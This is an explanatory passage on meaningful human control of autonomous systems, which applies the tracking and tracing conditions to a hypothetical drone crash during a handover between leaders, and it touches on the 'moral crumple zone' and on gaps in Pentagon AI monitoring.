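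In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued instead that people can keep meaningful control of a system without directing its every action if it meets two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to be able to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

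Drone 10 fails the tracking condition. Both leaders would have accepted a slower search to avoid injuring someone, but the allocation software used only data on equipment and flying time, and the image software failed to detect the cable. The handover adds another difficulty because the two leaders may have different reasons. The commander may want every farm searched first, while the second leader may care more about barns where people could be sheltering. The drone keeps following the commander's priorities until someone changes them, so a handover should include its goals and limits as well as the drone itself.

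The tracing condition depends on what the record contains. Suppose it looks like this:

| Time | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The software receives permission to reassign drones without asking | Duty manager |
| 09:05 | The minimum height is set at 10 metres | Commander, who has a map of the cables |
| 14:20 | Drone 10 moves from the farm to the barn | Software, using the 09:00 permission |
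| 14:22 | Drone 10 changes leader and keeps its task | Both leaders |
| 14:23 | Drone 10 hits a cable at 11 metres | Nobody makes a new decision |

The commander is mainly responsible, because he or she knew about the cables and still allowed flights at that height. The second leader might share the blame if the briefing showed the limit, but had only a minute to notice it. The handover therefore doesn't leave the crash without someone responsible, even though the person most at fault was no longer in charge of the drone when it happened.

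Tracing responsibility can also produce a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. The second leader is in that position if investigators look only at who had the drone at 14:23. To be fair, investigators also have to ask what each person knew and how long they had to act.

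Organisations may not collect the information this requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small share of more than 300. But monitoring has to start before an accident, because nobody can reconstruct a drone's decisions afterwards if it kept no record of them.
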